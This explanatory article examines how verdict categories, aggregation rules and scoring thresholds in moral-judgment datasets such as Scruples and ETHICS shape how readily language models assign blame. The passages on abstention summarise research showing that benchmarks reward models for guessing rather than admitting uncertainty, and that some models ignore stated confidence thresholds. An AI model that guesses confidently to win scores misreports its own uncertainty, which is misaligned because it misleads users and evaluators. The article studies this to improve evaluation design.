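# How verdict categories in moral, toxicity and preference datasets affect a model's readiness to assign blame

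## What verdict categories are and what they assume about blame

Verdict categories are the answers that a dataset or prompt allows for judging conduct, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", "toxic" or "not toxic", or a point on a scale. Researchers and AI companies collect human judgments in these categories to train language models and to test how closely a model's moral judgments match those of people. A label schema consists of the categories, their definitions, the question asked, and a rule for combining several people's answers. It also carries assumptions about moral situations. Some schemas, for instance, offer no way to answer that nobody did anything wrong. A model that learned from such answers, or has to choose among them, may blame people more or less often for reasons that have more to do with the schema than with the conduct.

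*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) uses a story from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conflicts. An eighteen-year-old with social anxiety asks her sister to go into a shop and buy her an emergency contraceptive. The shop keeps the packets locked up, so the buyer has to speak to an employee. The sister refuses, tells the eighteen-year-old to go in herself because she needs to stop being afraid of people, and is called a bad sister for it. The sister who refused is the narrator, the person who tells the story and asks for judgment.

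The format determines what an annotator (the person who supplies the judgment) can say about the narrator. With two categories, wrong and not wrong, the annotator judges only her refusal, not the sister who made the request. The forum's five verdicts cover both women and allow that both or neither were at fault. A graded scale, such as a blame rating from 0 to 100, can record a slight fault, but a 30 could also come from someone who is unsure whether the narrator did anything wrong. Chatbot developers often use another format, in which the annotator sees two replies to the narrator and picks the better one. If one reply tells her that she let her sister down and the other reassures her, an annotator may pick the critical reply because it is better written. That choice still becomes training data in favour of criticism, even though the annotator never answered a question about blame.

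### The five forum verdicts

The forum r/AmItheAsshole dates from June 2013, according to Dictionary.com's entry *AITA*. Its commenters judge each story with one of five tags and explain their choice. Sachdeva and van Nuenen copied the forum's definitions of these tags into their instructions to seven language models. The definitions are paraphrased below.

| Forum tag | Plain name | Definition |
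|---|---|---|
| YTA, "You're the Asshole" | author at fault | The narrator is at fault. |
| NTA, "Not the Asshole" | other at fault | The narrator is not to blame, and the other party is. |
| ESH, "Everyone Sucks Here" | everyone at fault | Both parties are to blame and should answer for it. |
| NAH, "No Assholes Here" | no one at fault | Neither party is to blame, and everyone's actions are justified. |
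| INFO, "Not Enough Info" | more information needed | The narrator has left out details that would settle the matter. |

The official definition of "Not the Asshole" clears the narrator and blames the other party, though the name suggests only the first. Poly.Land's blog post *There's Not Always a Jerk* (2019) reproduces the forum's voting table with the clause "and the other party is" in brackets, and the Dictionary.com entry includes it too, so the wording is not one research team's mistake.

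Many people who describe or reuse the verdicts drop the clause that blames other parties. VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides* gives the tag only as "not the asshole". *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) defines it as the narrator not being at fault, and the grading instructions in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) apply it to anyone who was "not in the wrong" or was justified. In an appendix to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) list one prompt that defines the category as the narrator not being in the wrong and another that adds that other parties are to blame.

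Models also blur the distinction. In the contraceptive case, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was given the official definition and chose "other at fault", even though it described the sister's request as reasonable in its explanation.

Read strictly, the schema has no category for a commenter who wants to clear the narrator but has no opinion about anyone else. That commenter must either blame the other party or declare everybody justified, which can produce odd-looking labels. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), which presents a dataset built from the forum, includes the story of a man who shut his door on a salesperson. All seven commenters cleared him, and the resulting label is that the salesperson was in the wrong.

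### Cause, wrongness, responsibility and blame

The word "fault" in these definitions covers several judgments, and some can be true when others are false. The narrator caused a harm if her refusal made a difference to what happened, such as her sister going home without the pill. She did wrong if the refusal broke a norm, such as the norm that sisters help each other in an emergency. She was responsible if she understood what she was doing and could have done otherwise. Blame goes further and is a response to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes it as responding in a particular way to something of negative significance about a person or their behaviour. A toddler who hits a playmate causes harm and breaks a norm but bears little responsibility. A surgeon is fully responsible for an incision, but nobody would blame her for it.

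Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, treat blame as a distinct kind of moral judgment. Their earlier paper, *At the Heart of Morality Lies Folk Psychology* (Guglielmo, Monroe and Malle, 2009), describes how people reach that judgment through an ordered series of questions. People ask whether an agent caused the outcome and then whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, they consider the agent's reasons. If not, they ask whether the agent could have prevented the outcome and should have done so. The narrator refused on purpose, so her case depends on her reasons. The forum's top commenter thought that teaching someone a lesson was a terrible reason when so much was at stake, and suspected a power play. If the narrator had instead promised to buy the pill and forgotten, the argument would have been about whether she could and should have remembered.

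Psychologists dispute the order in which people reach the four judgments, though the judgments remain distinct in any order. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) contrasts theories in which blame follows inferences about the agent's mind with theories in which blame comes first, and tries to integrate the two. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, which Barbara Spellman co-wrote in reply to the same three researchers' 2014 theory, argues that blame and causal reasoning may shape each other repeatedly. This matters for label design because, if blame can affect how a person sees the causes, an annotator who has to name a guilty party may also come to see the facts differently.

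Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review research on moral judgment and report that judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment also differ in how much weight they give to what a person intended or believed and to what happened. "Was it wrong?" and "Who is to blame?" are therefore different questions, and a dataset that asks one gives uncertain evidence about the other.

Language models show a related split between responsibility and fault. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, in 19 configurations, stories about patients whose drinking, smoking or other habits had contributed to their illness. The models rated the patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average on a five-point scale, close to the 4.42 average from people in an earlier study. But the models were much less willing than people to agree that it was the patient's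 own fault that they did not receive a kidney. The fault question came in a separate set of stories and concerned the lost kidney rather than the habit, so the gap cannot be attributed to the word "fault" alone.

### Four meanings of "no one is to blame"

A no-fault option covers cases in which no one involved is to blame. An annotator can have at least four reasons for choosing it. The conduct may have been justified, if the narrator had good enough reason to refuse, perhaps because there was plenty of time and her sister had asked for help in facing such situations. It may have been wrong but excused, if the narrator had no way of knowing how anxious her sister was. The harm may have been bad luck, if both sisters went in together and found the shelf empty. Or the case may be unproven, because the story leaves the annotator unsure what happened or why.

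In terms of Guglielmo and colleagues' questions, bad luck means no agent caused the outcome, a justification gives a sufficient reason for an intentional act, and an excuse typically shows that the agent could not have known or done better. A case is unproven when at least one of the questions is unanswered.

The forum's definition of "no one at fault" combines the claim that all actions are justified with the remark "Shit happens", which suggests bad luck. It has no separate wording for excuses. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote this definition without the forum's slang, one version kept only the justification ("all actions are justified") and another said only that no one is in the wrong. The "more information needed" category covers some unproven cases, but only those in which the narrator could have supplied the missing detail.

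In the contraceptive case, the label "no one at fault" merges two different judgments. Mistral 7B chose it and explained that both sisters had acted reasonably, which is a justification. GPT-4 also chose it but found "no clear right or wrong", which is closer to an admission that the case is undecidable.

A schema with two categories merges even more cases, because "not wrong" covers all four kinds as well as those in which somebody else is to blame. This matters because the grounds for the verdict respond differently to new facts. An excuse based on ignorance fails if the person turns out to have known, whereas a justification may still hold. The psychology magazine In-Mind points out that in ordinary life accused people offer excuses and justifications, and others revise their blame in response. A single label records the resulting judgment without the excuse or justification behind it.

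### From an annotator's click to a model's verdict

In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) collected 1,260,818 tagged comments on 7,500 forum posts and discarded the requests for more information. They grouped the remaining four verdicts into two classes, with "other at fault" and "no one at fault" as positive, and "author at fault" and "everyone at fault" as negative. The model therefore had no label showing whether the other party was at fault.

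Next came training. The model, a version of Google's early language model BERT, reads a comment and outputs a probability for each class. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the recorded answer by means of a quantity called cross-entropy,

loss = −Σ yₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the model's probability for category k and yₖ is the target. If the target is a single label, y is 1 for that category and 0 for the others. The loss is then smallest when the model puts all its probability on the recorded answer, and training adjusts the model step by step in that direction. A category that the schema lacks has no place in the sum, so the model cannot learn to give it. Once training was over, Botzer and colleagues ran the model on the highest-scoring comment under each post in ten other forums and assigned the resulting class to the post.

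Their model judges what a commenter thought of the narrator. A model that judges the story directly goes through the same steps with the story as its input, but someone must first combine many people's answers into one target, a step called aggregation. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* describes how the forum does this. After 18 hours, a bot takes the tag from the highest-scoring comment and makes it the verdict. Dataset builders more often count answers. If six annotators out of ten find the narrator at fault and four find no one at fault, a majority rule produces the target (1, 0) and discards the four dissenting answers. A soft label keeps the shares, (0.6, 0.4), so the loss is smallest when the model predicts those shares.

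Preference datasets pair a chosen reply with a rejected one. Training on them typically teaches a model to score the chosen reply higher, so blame affects the training only as far as it influenced the choice. Current chatbots learn from a mixture of ordinary text, written demonstrations and preferences, which makes it hard to trace a particular verdict to a particular set of categories.

Verdict categories also affect a model's answers when someone questions it after training. The elicitation format includes the labels offered, the order of verdict and explanation, and whether the model may answer freely. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses a different set of answers for each of three sources of cases: the letters A and B, the phrases "It's good", "It's wrong" and "It's acceptable", and the forum verdicts. The A-or-B prompt also forbids the model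 to begin with "I cannot", which makes it a forced choice, meaning the model must pick a listed answer and cannot abstain or qualify it.

The effects of training labels and of answer options need separate experiments. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the same four models in two conditions. In one, the models had to pick a forum verdict. In the other, they received only the story, and another model sorted their free replies into verdicts afterwards. The models judged the narrator solely at fault about four times as often when they had to pick a verdict. Training cannot explain that difference, since the models did not change between conditions. To measure the effect of training labels, an experimenter has to train models on different labels and then ask them all the same question.

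### Measuring readiness to assign blame

Readiness to assign blame is how often a model finds a person at fault in a given set of cases, and how much evidence it needs to do so. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the model assigns blame, but that share depends on whose blame is counted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count "author at fault" and "everyone at fault" as verdicts against the narrator. By that rule, the bot records in *amitheasshole flairs* suggest that the forum blamed the narrator in about 20% of posts between November 2022 and April 2023. Another 72% were tagged "other at fault". Under the official definition of that tag, somebody was to blame in 92% of posts, but if commenters use it simply to acquit the narrator, the records establish blame in only 20%. The share also depends on the cases, so it can be used to compare two models only when both have judged the same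 ones.

False blame is blame that a human reference does not support. Botzer and colleagues count this error whenever their model gives a negative label to a comment that cleared the narrator. The model was right 89% of the time, but it gave a blaming label to roughly 8 in every 100 comments that cleared the narrator, a figure derived from its error rates and the number of comments in each class. The measure depends on the quality of the human reference. If the human judges had no way to answer that no one was at fault, a model that finds no fault will look too lenient even if it is correct.

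The third measure is the evidence threshold, which is how confident a judge must be in a person's guilt before assigning blame. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities set standards of evidence for blame, because blaming burdens the critic, the accused and the community, and that they expect people to point to evidence when they blame. Decision theory gives a formula for the threshold. Let p be the probability that the person is at fault, F the harm of blaming an innocent person and M the harm of clearing a guilty one. Blame has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which means p must exceed F / (F + M). A judge who thinks false blame is three times as bad as a missed offence should therefore blame only when p is above 75%, while one who thinks the two errors are equally bad should blame when it is above 50%.

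To measure this threshold, an experimenter has to vary the evidence and see where the model's verdict changes. Verdicts on a fixed set of cases aren't enough, because a high share of blame may come from a low threshold or from a more negative view of what people did. Hosseini and colleagues did something close to this when they varied what the patient could have known about the health risks. The models made little distinction between patients who knew and patients who could easily have found out, but assigned much less responsibility and fault to those with no access to the information. People's ratings barely changed across these conditions.

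## How a set of categories can change the rate of blame by itself

Two datasets can record different rates of blame for the same opinions, because the categories and the counting rule determine how opinions become labels. Suppose 100 judges read the story of the two sisters and make up their minds before seeing a list of answers. 36 blame only the narrator, 24 blame only her sister, 30 blame no one and 10 blame both. They then honestly answer whatever question they are given.

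| What the dataset builder does | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Offers all four categories and takes the commonest answer | 36 author, 30 no one, 24 other, 10 everyone | Narrator at fault |
| Asks "Is the author at fault?" | 46 yes, 54 no | Narrator not at fault |
| Keeps only the "author" and "other" answers | 36 author, 24 other | Narrator at fault, by 60% to 40% |
| Asks "Is anyone at fault?" | 70 yes, 30 no | Someone at fault |

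The most common answer is that the narrator is at fault, because the 54 judges who would clear her split their votes between two categories. In the yes-or-no version, those 54 give the same answer, and the 10 who blame both sisters are counted with the judges who blame only the narrator. Botzer and colleagues also combined "other at fault" and "no one at fault" into one class, so a majority vote using their two classes would clear the narrator too.

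Finer categories can change the result again. If a schema replaces "author at fault" with "slightly at fault" and "seriously at fault", and the 36 judges split evenly between them, each new category gets 18 votes and "no one at fault" wins with 30. Separate categories for justified and excused conduct would split the no-fault votes in the same way. If a label needs more than half the votes, the four original categories produce no label. If the builder then drops the story, the dataset loses a case on which people disagree.

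A builder can also remove a category in two ways, by discarding the answers in it or by making those judges choose again from the remaining categories. The table shows the first, with 40 answers discarded. If those judges instead had to choose between the two sisters, the votes against the narrator could range from 36 to 76, and she would lose the vote if at least 15 of the 40 judges picked her. A judge who blames no one might well choose "other at fault", since it is the only remaining answer that clears the narrator, even though it accuses her sister.

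In the last row, 70 of the 100 judges think someone is at fault, but only 46 blame the narrator and 34 blame her sister, so there is no majority against either woman. If "author" and "other" are the only answers, every judge has to blame someone, and the share who assign blame rises from 70% to 100%.

### The same arithmetic on real judgments

Scruples, a dataset that Lourie and colleagues built from forum comments, allows the same calculation on real answers. Its development set, which is kept apart from the training data, holds 52,433 individual judgments on 2,500 stories. Of these judgments, 29.8% blame the author, 54.4% the other party, 4.8% everyone and 8.9% no one. The remaining 2.1% are requests for more information.

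The first three categories all blame someone, and together they make up 89.0% of the judgments. If a dataset builder keeps only the two most common categories, 84.2% of the judgments remain, and all of them blame someone. The share for "author at fault" rises from 29.8% to 35.4% (29.8 / 84.2).

Much of that rise disappears if "everyone at fault" also counts as blaming the narrator, as it should when the question is whether she did wrong. By that count, 34.6% of the original judgments blame her, and the cut to two categories adds less than one percentage point. The share blaming the other party rises more, from 59.2% to 64.6%. On this forum, dropping the smaller categories would remove every story in which people saw no wrongdoing, and most of the added blame would fall on people who never told their side.

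These percentages are based on the official meaning of "other at fault", which many commenters may not intend. They are also percentages of judgments, not of stories. Some stories attracted thousands more judgments than others, so a few heavily discussed stories can shift the totals towards their own verdicts.

### How rare categories disappear from a model's answers

Each story in Scruples also has a single label, the category with the most votes. For the 100 judges that label is "author at fault", and it doesn't record the 30 who blamed no one. If a dataset held a thousand stories with the same split, all of them would be labeled "author at fault", and a model trained on those labels would learn that "no one at fault" never happens.

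Real stories differ, and in some of them "no one at fault" gets the most votes. The category can still disappear at the next step, when the model gives its answer. Take ten stories that a model cannot tell apart, of which six have the label "author at fault", three "no one at fault" and one "everyone at fault". The total cross-entropy loss on them is

−(6 log p_author + 3 log p_no one + log p_everyone),

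which is smallest at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model has now learned the correct proportions. But if it always gives its most probable category, it answers "author at fault" ten times out of ten. Random draws from its probabilities would bring the rarer verdicts back. Soft labels alone would not, since a model that reproduced the 100 judges' shares exactly would still have "author at fault" on top.

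The scores that Lourie and colleagues report fit this account. They average the F1 scores for the five categories, counting each equally. A category's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it uses the category and how many of the category's cases it finds. A baseline that always answers "other at fault" scored 0.164 on the development set. A random forest, a conventional classifier trained on the words in the stories, also scored 0.164, as it would if it gave only that answer. A model that scored perfectly on the two most common categories and zero on the rest would average 0.4, and the best language model reached 0.346. The scores don't show which categories the language models used, but the models probably had little skill with the rare ones.

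The baseline's score can also be used to estimate how often "other at fault" was the top category. If that category is the label for a share s of the stories, the baseline has an F1 of 2s / (1 + s) on it and zero on the other four. An average F1 of 0.164 then gives an s of about 70%, whereas "other at fault" made up 54.4% of individual judgments. Choosing one winner per story probably accounts for part of the increase, and the uneven number of comments may account for some too.

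Majority voting tends to make the more common verdict even more common. If each judge has a 60% chance of blaming the narrator, a majority of five judges blames her 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so 85% of the time. If each judge has a 30% chance of blaming her, a majority of five does so 16% of the time. The same rule can therefore raise or lower the rate of blame, depending on whether each judge's chance of blaming her is above or below 50%.

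According to the theory in *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022), when a model that chooses between two categories is trained on majority labels, its scores become too extreme, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of labellers. Training on every individual label avoids this problem if the model's assumptions about how people label are correct. In the paper's experiments, on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, training on individual labels also gave better-calibrated predictions, meaning that the model's probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. Majority labels give more robust estimates when the model's assumptions about labelling are wrong.

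Their theory assumes that all labellers apply the same standard, with some chance variation. That may be true when people label a blurred photograph, but people who disagree about the sisters may have different standards for what sisters owe each other.

### The threshold for blame

A single judge who is unsure must decide how probable fault has to be before "at fault" is the better answer. The formula in the previous section divides the harm of false blame by the combined harm of false and missed blame, which gives a threshold of 0.5 when the two are equally bad and 0.75 when false blame is three times as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* applies the same reasoning to criminal trials, where a court that considers a false conviction nine times as bad as a false acquittal should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9.

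A label schema rarely specifies how bad each kind of error is, but a model trained on it still ends up with a threshold for assigning blame. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and, with two categories, implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5. In a moral dataset, using that threshold amounts to treating a false accusation and a missed offence as equally bad, whether or not the dataset's builder thinks they are.

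With more than two categories, an answer can win with a probability well below one half; with four, just over 25% can be enough. If a model took the 100 judges' shares as its own probabilities, it would answer "author at fault" at 36%. Adding the share for "everyone at fault" would bring the probability that the narrator did wrong to only 46%. With two categories, that would be too low to assign blame if wrongly blaming and wrongly excusing the narrator were treated as equally bad.

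Elkan's general rule is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the most probable one. Suppose each person wrongly blamed or wrongly cleared adds one point to the cost. "Author at fault" would be wrong about the narrator with probability 0.54 and about her sister with probability 0.34, for an expected cost of 0.88. "No one at fault" would have an expected cost of 0.46 + 0.34 = 0.80, the lowest of the four verdicts. The model should therefore blame no one if it is scored on the number of people it misjudges, even though it should blame the narrator if it is scored on the number of wrong verdicts.

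Removing training examples can also move the threshold. Elkan gives a formula for the effect of changing the number of negative examples, which here are stories where the narrator is not at fault. If a builder deletes half of them at random, the odds of fault in the remaining data double. A 0.5 probability threshold for blame on the reduced data is therefore equivalent to a threshold of one third on the original data.

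Dropping the "no one at fault" category also deletes negative examples, but not at random, so the extra blame should fall mainly on stories that resemble the deleted ones. How closely a real model follows the formula is uncertain. Elkan argued that rebalancing the data has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommended adjusting the decision rule instead.

The rate of blame depends on the cases as well as the threshold. If a model assigns an 80% probability of fault in every story in a test set, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 doesn't change any verdicts, but raising it to 0.85 clears everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the ratio of false convictions to false acquittals likewise depends on how the probabilities of guilt are distributed.

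A model's probability is also somewhat ambiguous. Lourie and colleagues note that a prediction of 0.5 could mean either an even chance that everyone will pick a category or certainty that half of people will. The cost formula needs the probability that the narrator is at fault, which the share of commenters who blame her can at best approximate.

### When asking for more information earns nothing

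Whether an unsure model has any reason to ask a question before blaming anyone depends on how its answers are scored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse tests of factual knowledge that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer, an "I don't know" or a request for clarification. They prove that abstaining is never the best response on such tests, whatever the test-taker believes, because it always scores zero, while any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

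*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that in a multiple-choice test, random guessing scores better than declining to answer, regardless of what the model knows. With four verdicts and one recorded answer per story, a random guess matches the record a quarter of the time.

The same argument applies to "more information needed" when a dataset's answer key omits that category. Botzer and colleagues, for example, discarded comments that gave this verdict. Suppose the story doesn't say whether the sister had time to find another shop, and a model estimates a 40% chance that the recorded verdict is "author at fault". Blaming the author has an expected score of 0.4, while asking about the other shop scores zero.

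Guessing produces blame only if a blaming verdict is the best guess, which it usually is given the share of each verdict in Scruples. A model with no information about a story would do best to answer "other at fault", which agrees with 54.4% of judgments, so it would blame somebody every time. In a dataset where most stories were judged "no one at fault", the same incentive would lead that model to blame no one.

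Scruples includes "more information needed" among its labels, but a model earns credit for that answer only when it was also the commenters' most common one. A model that is unsure about a story still does better by guessing the commenters' verdict when they were confident. Choosing this label is therefore a prediction about the commenters, and it gives the model no way to report its own doubt.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a mistake loses t / (1 − t). At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it is 3 (the preprint says 2, but the formula gives 3). Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule on a different scale and adds that such a rule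 is an incentive and doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

For moral verdicts, a penalty that is the same for all mistakes would still treat false blame and missed blame as equally bad. Suppose instead that the penalty is 3 for false blame, 1 for missed blame and 0.5 for requesting more information. Clearing the narrator then has the lowest expected penalty when the probability that she is at fault is below 0.5, blaming her has the lowest when it is above about 0.83, and asking has the lowest in between. If the penalty for asking is 0.75 or more, asking is never better than both verdicts. A builder can therefore list "more information needed" among the answers and still set its penalty so high that a model has no reason to choose it.

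### Forced choices and cut points

The 100 judges had firm opinions, but some annotators will find more than one answer reasonable. In a different group of 100 asked whether the narrator did wrong, 30 might accept only "yes", 40 only "no", and 30 either answer. A forced choice could then give anything from 30% to 60% "yes". If it gives 45%, nobody can tell from the answers whether 45 people would accept only "yes", or 30 would and another 15 picked "yes" but would also have accepted "no".

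Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, prove a general version of this. Even if raters make no mistakes, a researcher can recover their full views from forced-choice answers only if there is an option for every combination of answers a rater might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, they suggest adding "Maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In the example, the builder would then see the 30, 40 and 30. Someone would still have to decide whether "Maybe" counts as blame, and the rate would be 60% if it does and 30% if it doesn't.

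Graded scales also require a decision about where blame starts. Suppose 35% of ratings on a seven-point blame scale are from 1 to 3, 25% are 4, and 40% are from 5 to 7. The same ratings give a blame rate of 40% if blame starts at 5 and 65% if it starts at 4.

The verdict can also depend on whether ratings are converted to categories before or after they are combined. Suppose 51 judges rate the narrator's blame at 55 out of 100 and 49 rate it at 0. A dataset builder who counts each rating above 50 as a vote for blame and takes the majority will blame her, but one who averages the ratings first will get about 28, which is below 50, and clear her.

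Cut points can also be set on the share of annotators who choose an option. Guerdan and colleagues describe a rule that marks an item as positive when that share reaches a cutoff, which they call a policy determination. Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, uses a cutoff of 0.5. In the sisters' story, 46% of the 100 judges went against the narrator, so it counts as a case of no blame at 0.5 but would count as a case of blame at 0.4. Raising the cutoff can only reduce the number of positive items, so a research team can use a higher one to get a lower rate of toxicity or blame from the same ratings.

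### Whether opinions stay fixed

All these calculations assume that annotators' opinions stay the same when the options change. Theory can't show whether they do. An annotator who sees only "author" and "other" might reread the story looking for a culprit and come to believe there is one. Another might notice the "no one at fault" option and reconsider a judgment that had seemed obvious.

The arithmetic sets limits that an experiment can test. If the original 100 judges had to choose between the two sisters, fixed opinions could not explain more than 76 of them blaming the narrator, because only 76 had either blamed her already or lost their preferred answer. A count between 36 and 76 would fit fixed opinions, but also some changes of mind.

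Models may also fail to follow the incentives that theory describes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models and stated the confidence threshold in the prompt. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher threshold should have produced more abstentions.

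Larger models came closer to the theory. Moon summarises a case study of four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstains would have.

Moon also checked whether the small models' decisions were consistent with fixed beliefs. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same can't sensibly decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, individual model versions broke this rule on up to 40% of questions. On those questions, either the model's confidence changed with the prompt's wording or the model wasn't applying the threshold to its confidence at all.

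## Label sets in moral judgment datasets

Papers on moral judgment datasets describe the categories and counting rules, often in an appendix. These descriptions show what an answer such as "not wrong" meant to the people who gave it, and which cases the builders removed before any model was trained or tested on them, but they can't show how a label set changes a model. The previous section imagined 100 judges who split 46 to 54 over the sister who refused to buy the contraceptive. Her story is a useful test case because the datasets below would treat it very differently.

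### Two kinds of question in Scruples

Lourie and colleagues gathered forum posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and kept 32,766 stories with 626,714 judgments, a median of eight per story. The task is to predict who the community thinks was in the wrong, whether or not the community is right, with one category for each of the five forum verdicts.

The wording in Scruples differs from the forum's. Commenters decide who is to blame, while Lourie and colleagues treat each vote as an opinion about who broke a norm. A commenter who thinks the narrator broke a norm but had a good excuse might choose "no one at fault", which Scruples counts as a vote that nobody was wrong.

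The team collected the votes with a program that searched for the forum's tags in direct replies to each post. Its filters removed deleted comments, very short comments and comments by moderators. The team also dropped posts whose original text it could not recover, because narrators can edit a post after reading the replies and give away the verdict. In a check against hand-labelled comments, the program found 94% of the votes for "other at fault" but only 86% of those for "no one at fault" and 78% of the requests for more information. Correcting for these errors would raise the no-fault share of the judgments from 8.9% to just under 10%. The correction is rough, because the 625 comments in the check probably included only a few dozen no-fault votes, but it suggests that the program's errors made the forum look slightly readier to blame than it was.

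Scruples counts every comment as one vote, however many upvotes it received. The forum's bot uses the verdict of the highest-scoring comment, so a story's verdict can differ between the forum and the dataset. Lourie and colleagues published the vote counts along with the winning label, so others can apply a different rule to the counts.

The second part of Scruples contains 10,000 pairs of actions. The team randomly paired short phrases from the post titles. For each pair, five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose the less ethical action. One pair compares asking a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the request for quiet as less ethical, though many people would see nothing wrong with either action.

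Asking which of two actions is less ethical has no answer when both are harmless or equally bad. The answers rank actions but don't establish where wrongness begins. Lourie and colleagues wanted a ranking because norms differ in importance, and the five verdicts don't record whether the person at fault forgot to say thank you or hurt someone. But if someone later read "less ethical" as "unethical", half of the actions in the pairs would count as wrong, whatever they were.

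The phrases also omit most of the context. Workers judging the parsley example don't know whether the roommate hated parsley or had asked for it. The team also vetted its workers with a method that scores their reliability by how well they agree with one another. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it could also exclude a careful worker with unusual moral views.

### "Not clearly wrong" in ETHICS

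*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The commonsense part, with about 21,800 scenarios, comes closest to a test of blame. A model reads a first-person account and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as they did.

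Workers wrote the short scenarios in pairs. In one, the narrator had to do something clearly wrong, and in the other something "not clearly wrong". The second instruction covers acts as different as returning a lost wallet, eating toast, and telling a lie that half of readers would forgive. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and the team kept it if at least four agreed.

This filter probably removed many doubtful cases, but perhaps not all of them. If the five workers were choosing between the same two categories, they could all have labeled an act "not clearly wrong" because none of them was sure about it. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, their prompt for the short scenarios dropped the word "clearly" and used the labels "wrong" and "not wrong". A reader of those labels would think the workers had judged such an act not wrong, when they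 may only have been unsure.

On its own, the original wording should make a model slower to blame, because it groups every doubtful act with the innocent ones. But Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that the text contains everything relevant to the verdict, which should make a model quicker to blame. They therefore treat "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might say it after a rescue. A model trained on such examples has no "more information needed" option, and the correct answer to a suspicious sentence with no context is that the narrator did wrong.

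The long scenarios, of one to six paragraphs, come from the same forum as Scruples. Each comment that clearly judged the narrator added its upvotes to "wrong" or "not wrong". The team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% on one side, and removed highly sexual or political posts. The appendix gives no rule for the forum's smaller categories. "Everyone at fault" presumably counted as "wrong" and "no one at fault" as "not wrong", since both judge the narrator.

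Finally, the team discarded some of the remaining posts to balance the two labels. This is common in machine learning, but it affects how readily a model assigns blame. Suppose that 20% of the posts that passed the vote filter had gone against the narrator. Balancing raises that to 50%, which multiplies the odds of fault by four. By Elkan's formula, a probability threshold of 0.5 for blame on the balanced data is equivalent to a threshold of 0.2 on the posts before balancing. In general, the equivalent threshold is the share of posts labelled "wrong" before balancing. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report that share, so the size of the shift is unknown. If the test data have the same balance, a model's accuracy on them would not reveal the shift.

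The sisters' story would have been filtered out, because with one vote per judge only 54% would clear the narrator, and the filter requires 95% agreement. It could instead have entered a separate set of about 1,000 unlabeled, contested stories, for which agreement had to be between 40% and 60%. The dataset therefore has no stories with agreement between 60% and 95%.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models are less certain about stories that people disagree on. They measured how often a model was less certain about a random contested story than about a random clear one, so guessing would score 50%. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. The best of them, RoBERTa-large, had reached 90.4% accuracy on the ordinary commonsense test, where people agreed on the verdicts, but its confidence only weakly indicated which stories were contested. The team had no comparison model trained on contested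 stories, so it is unclear whether filtering them out caused the weak result.

Small changes in wording can also reverse a two-category model's verdict. In one sentence, a narrator advises a woman to be sterilised. Changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability of "clearly wrong" from 55% to 46% in BERT-base, the smallest model the team trained. This was enough to reverse the verdict, although a graded answer would have barely changed.

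Agreement also depends on who labels the scenarios. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. When ten workers from India labelled each short test scenario, their majority label matched the existing one 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that idioms and misunderstandings explained many of the differences.

### Norms and stories written to order

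Two other datasets do not ask annotators for a verdict on a finished story. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe both in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* because they used them to train the Delphi system.

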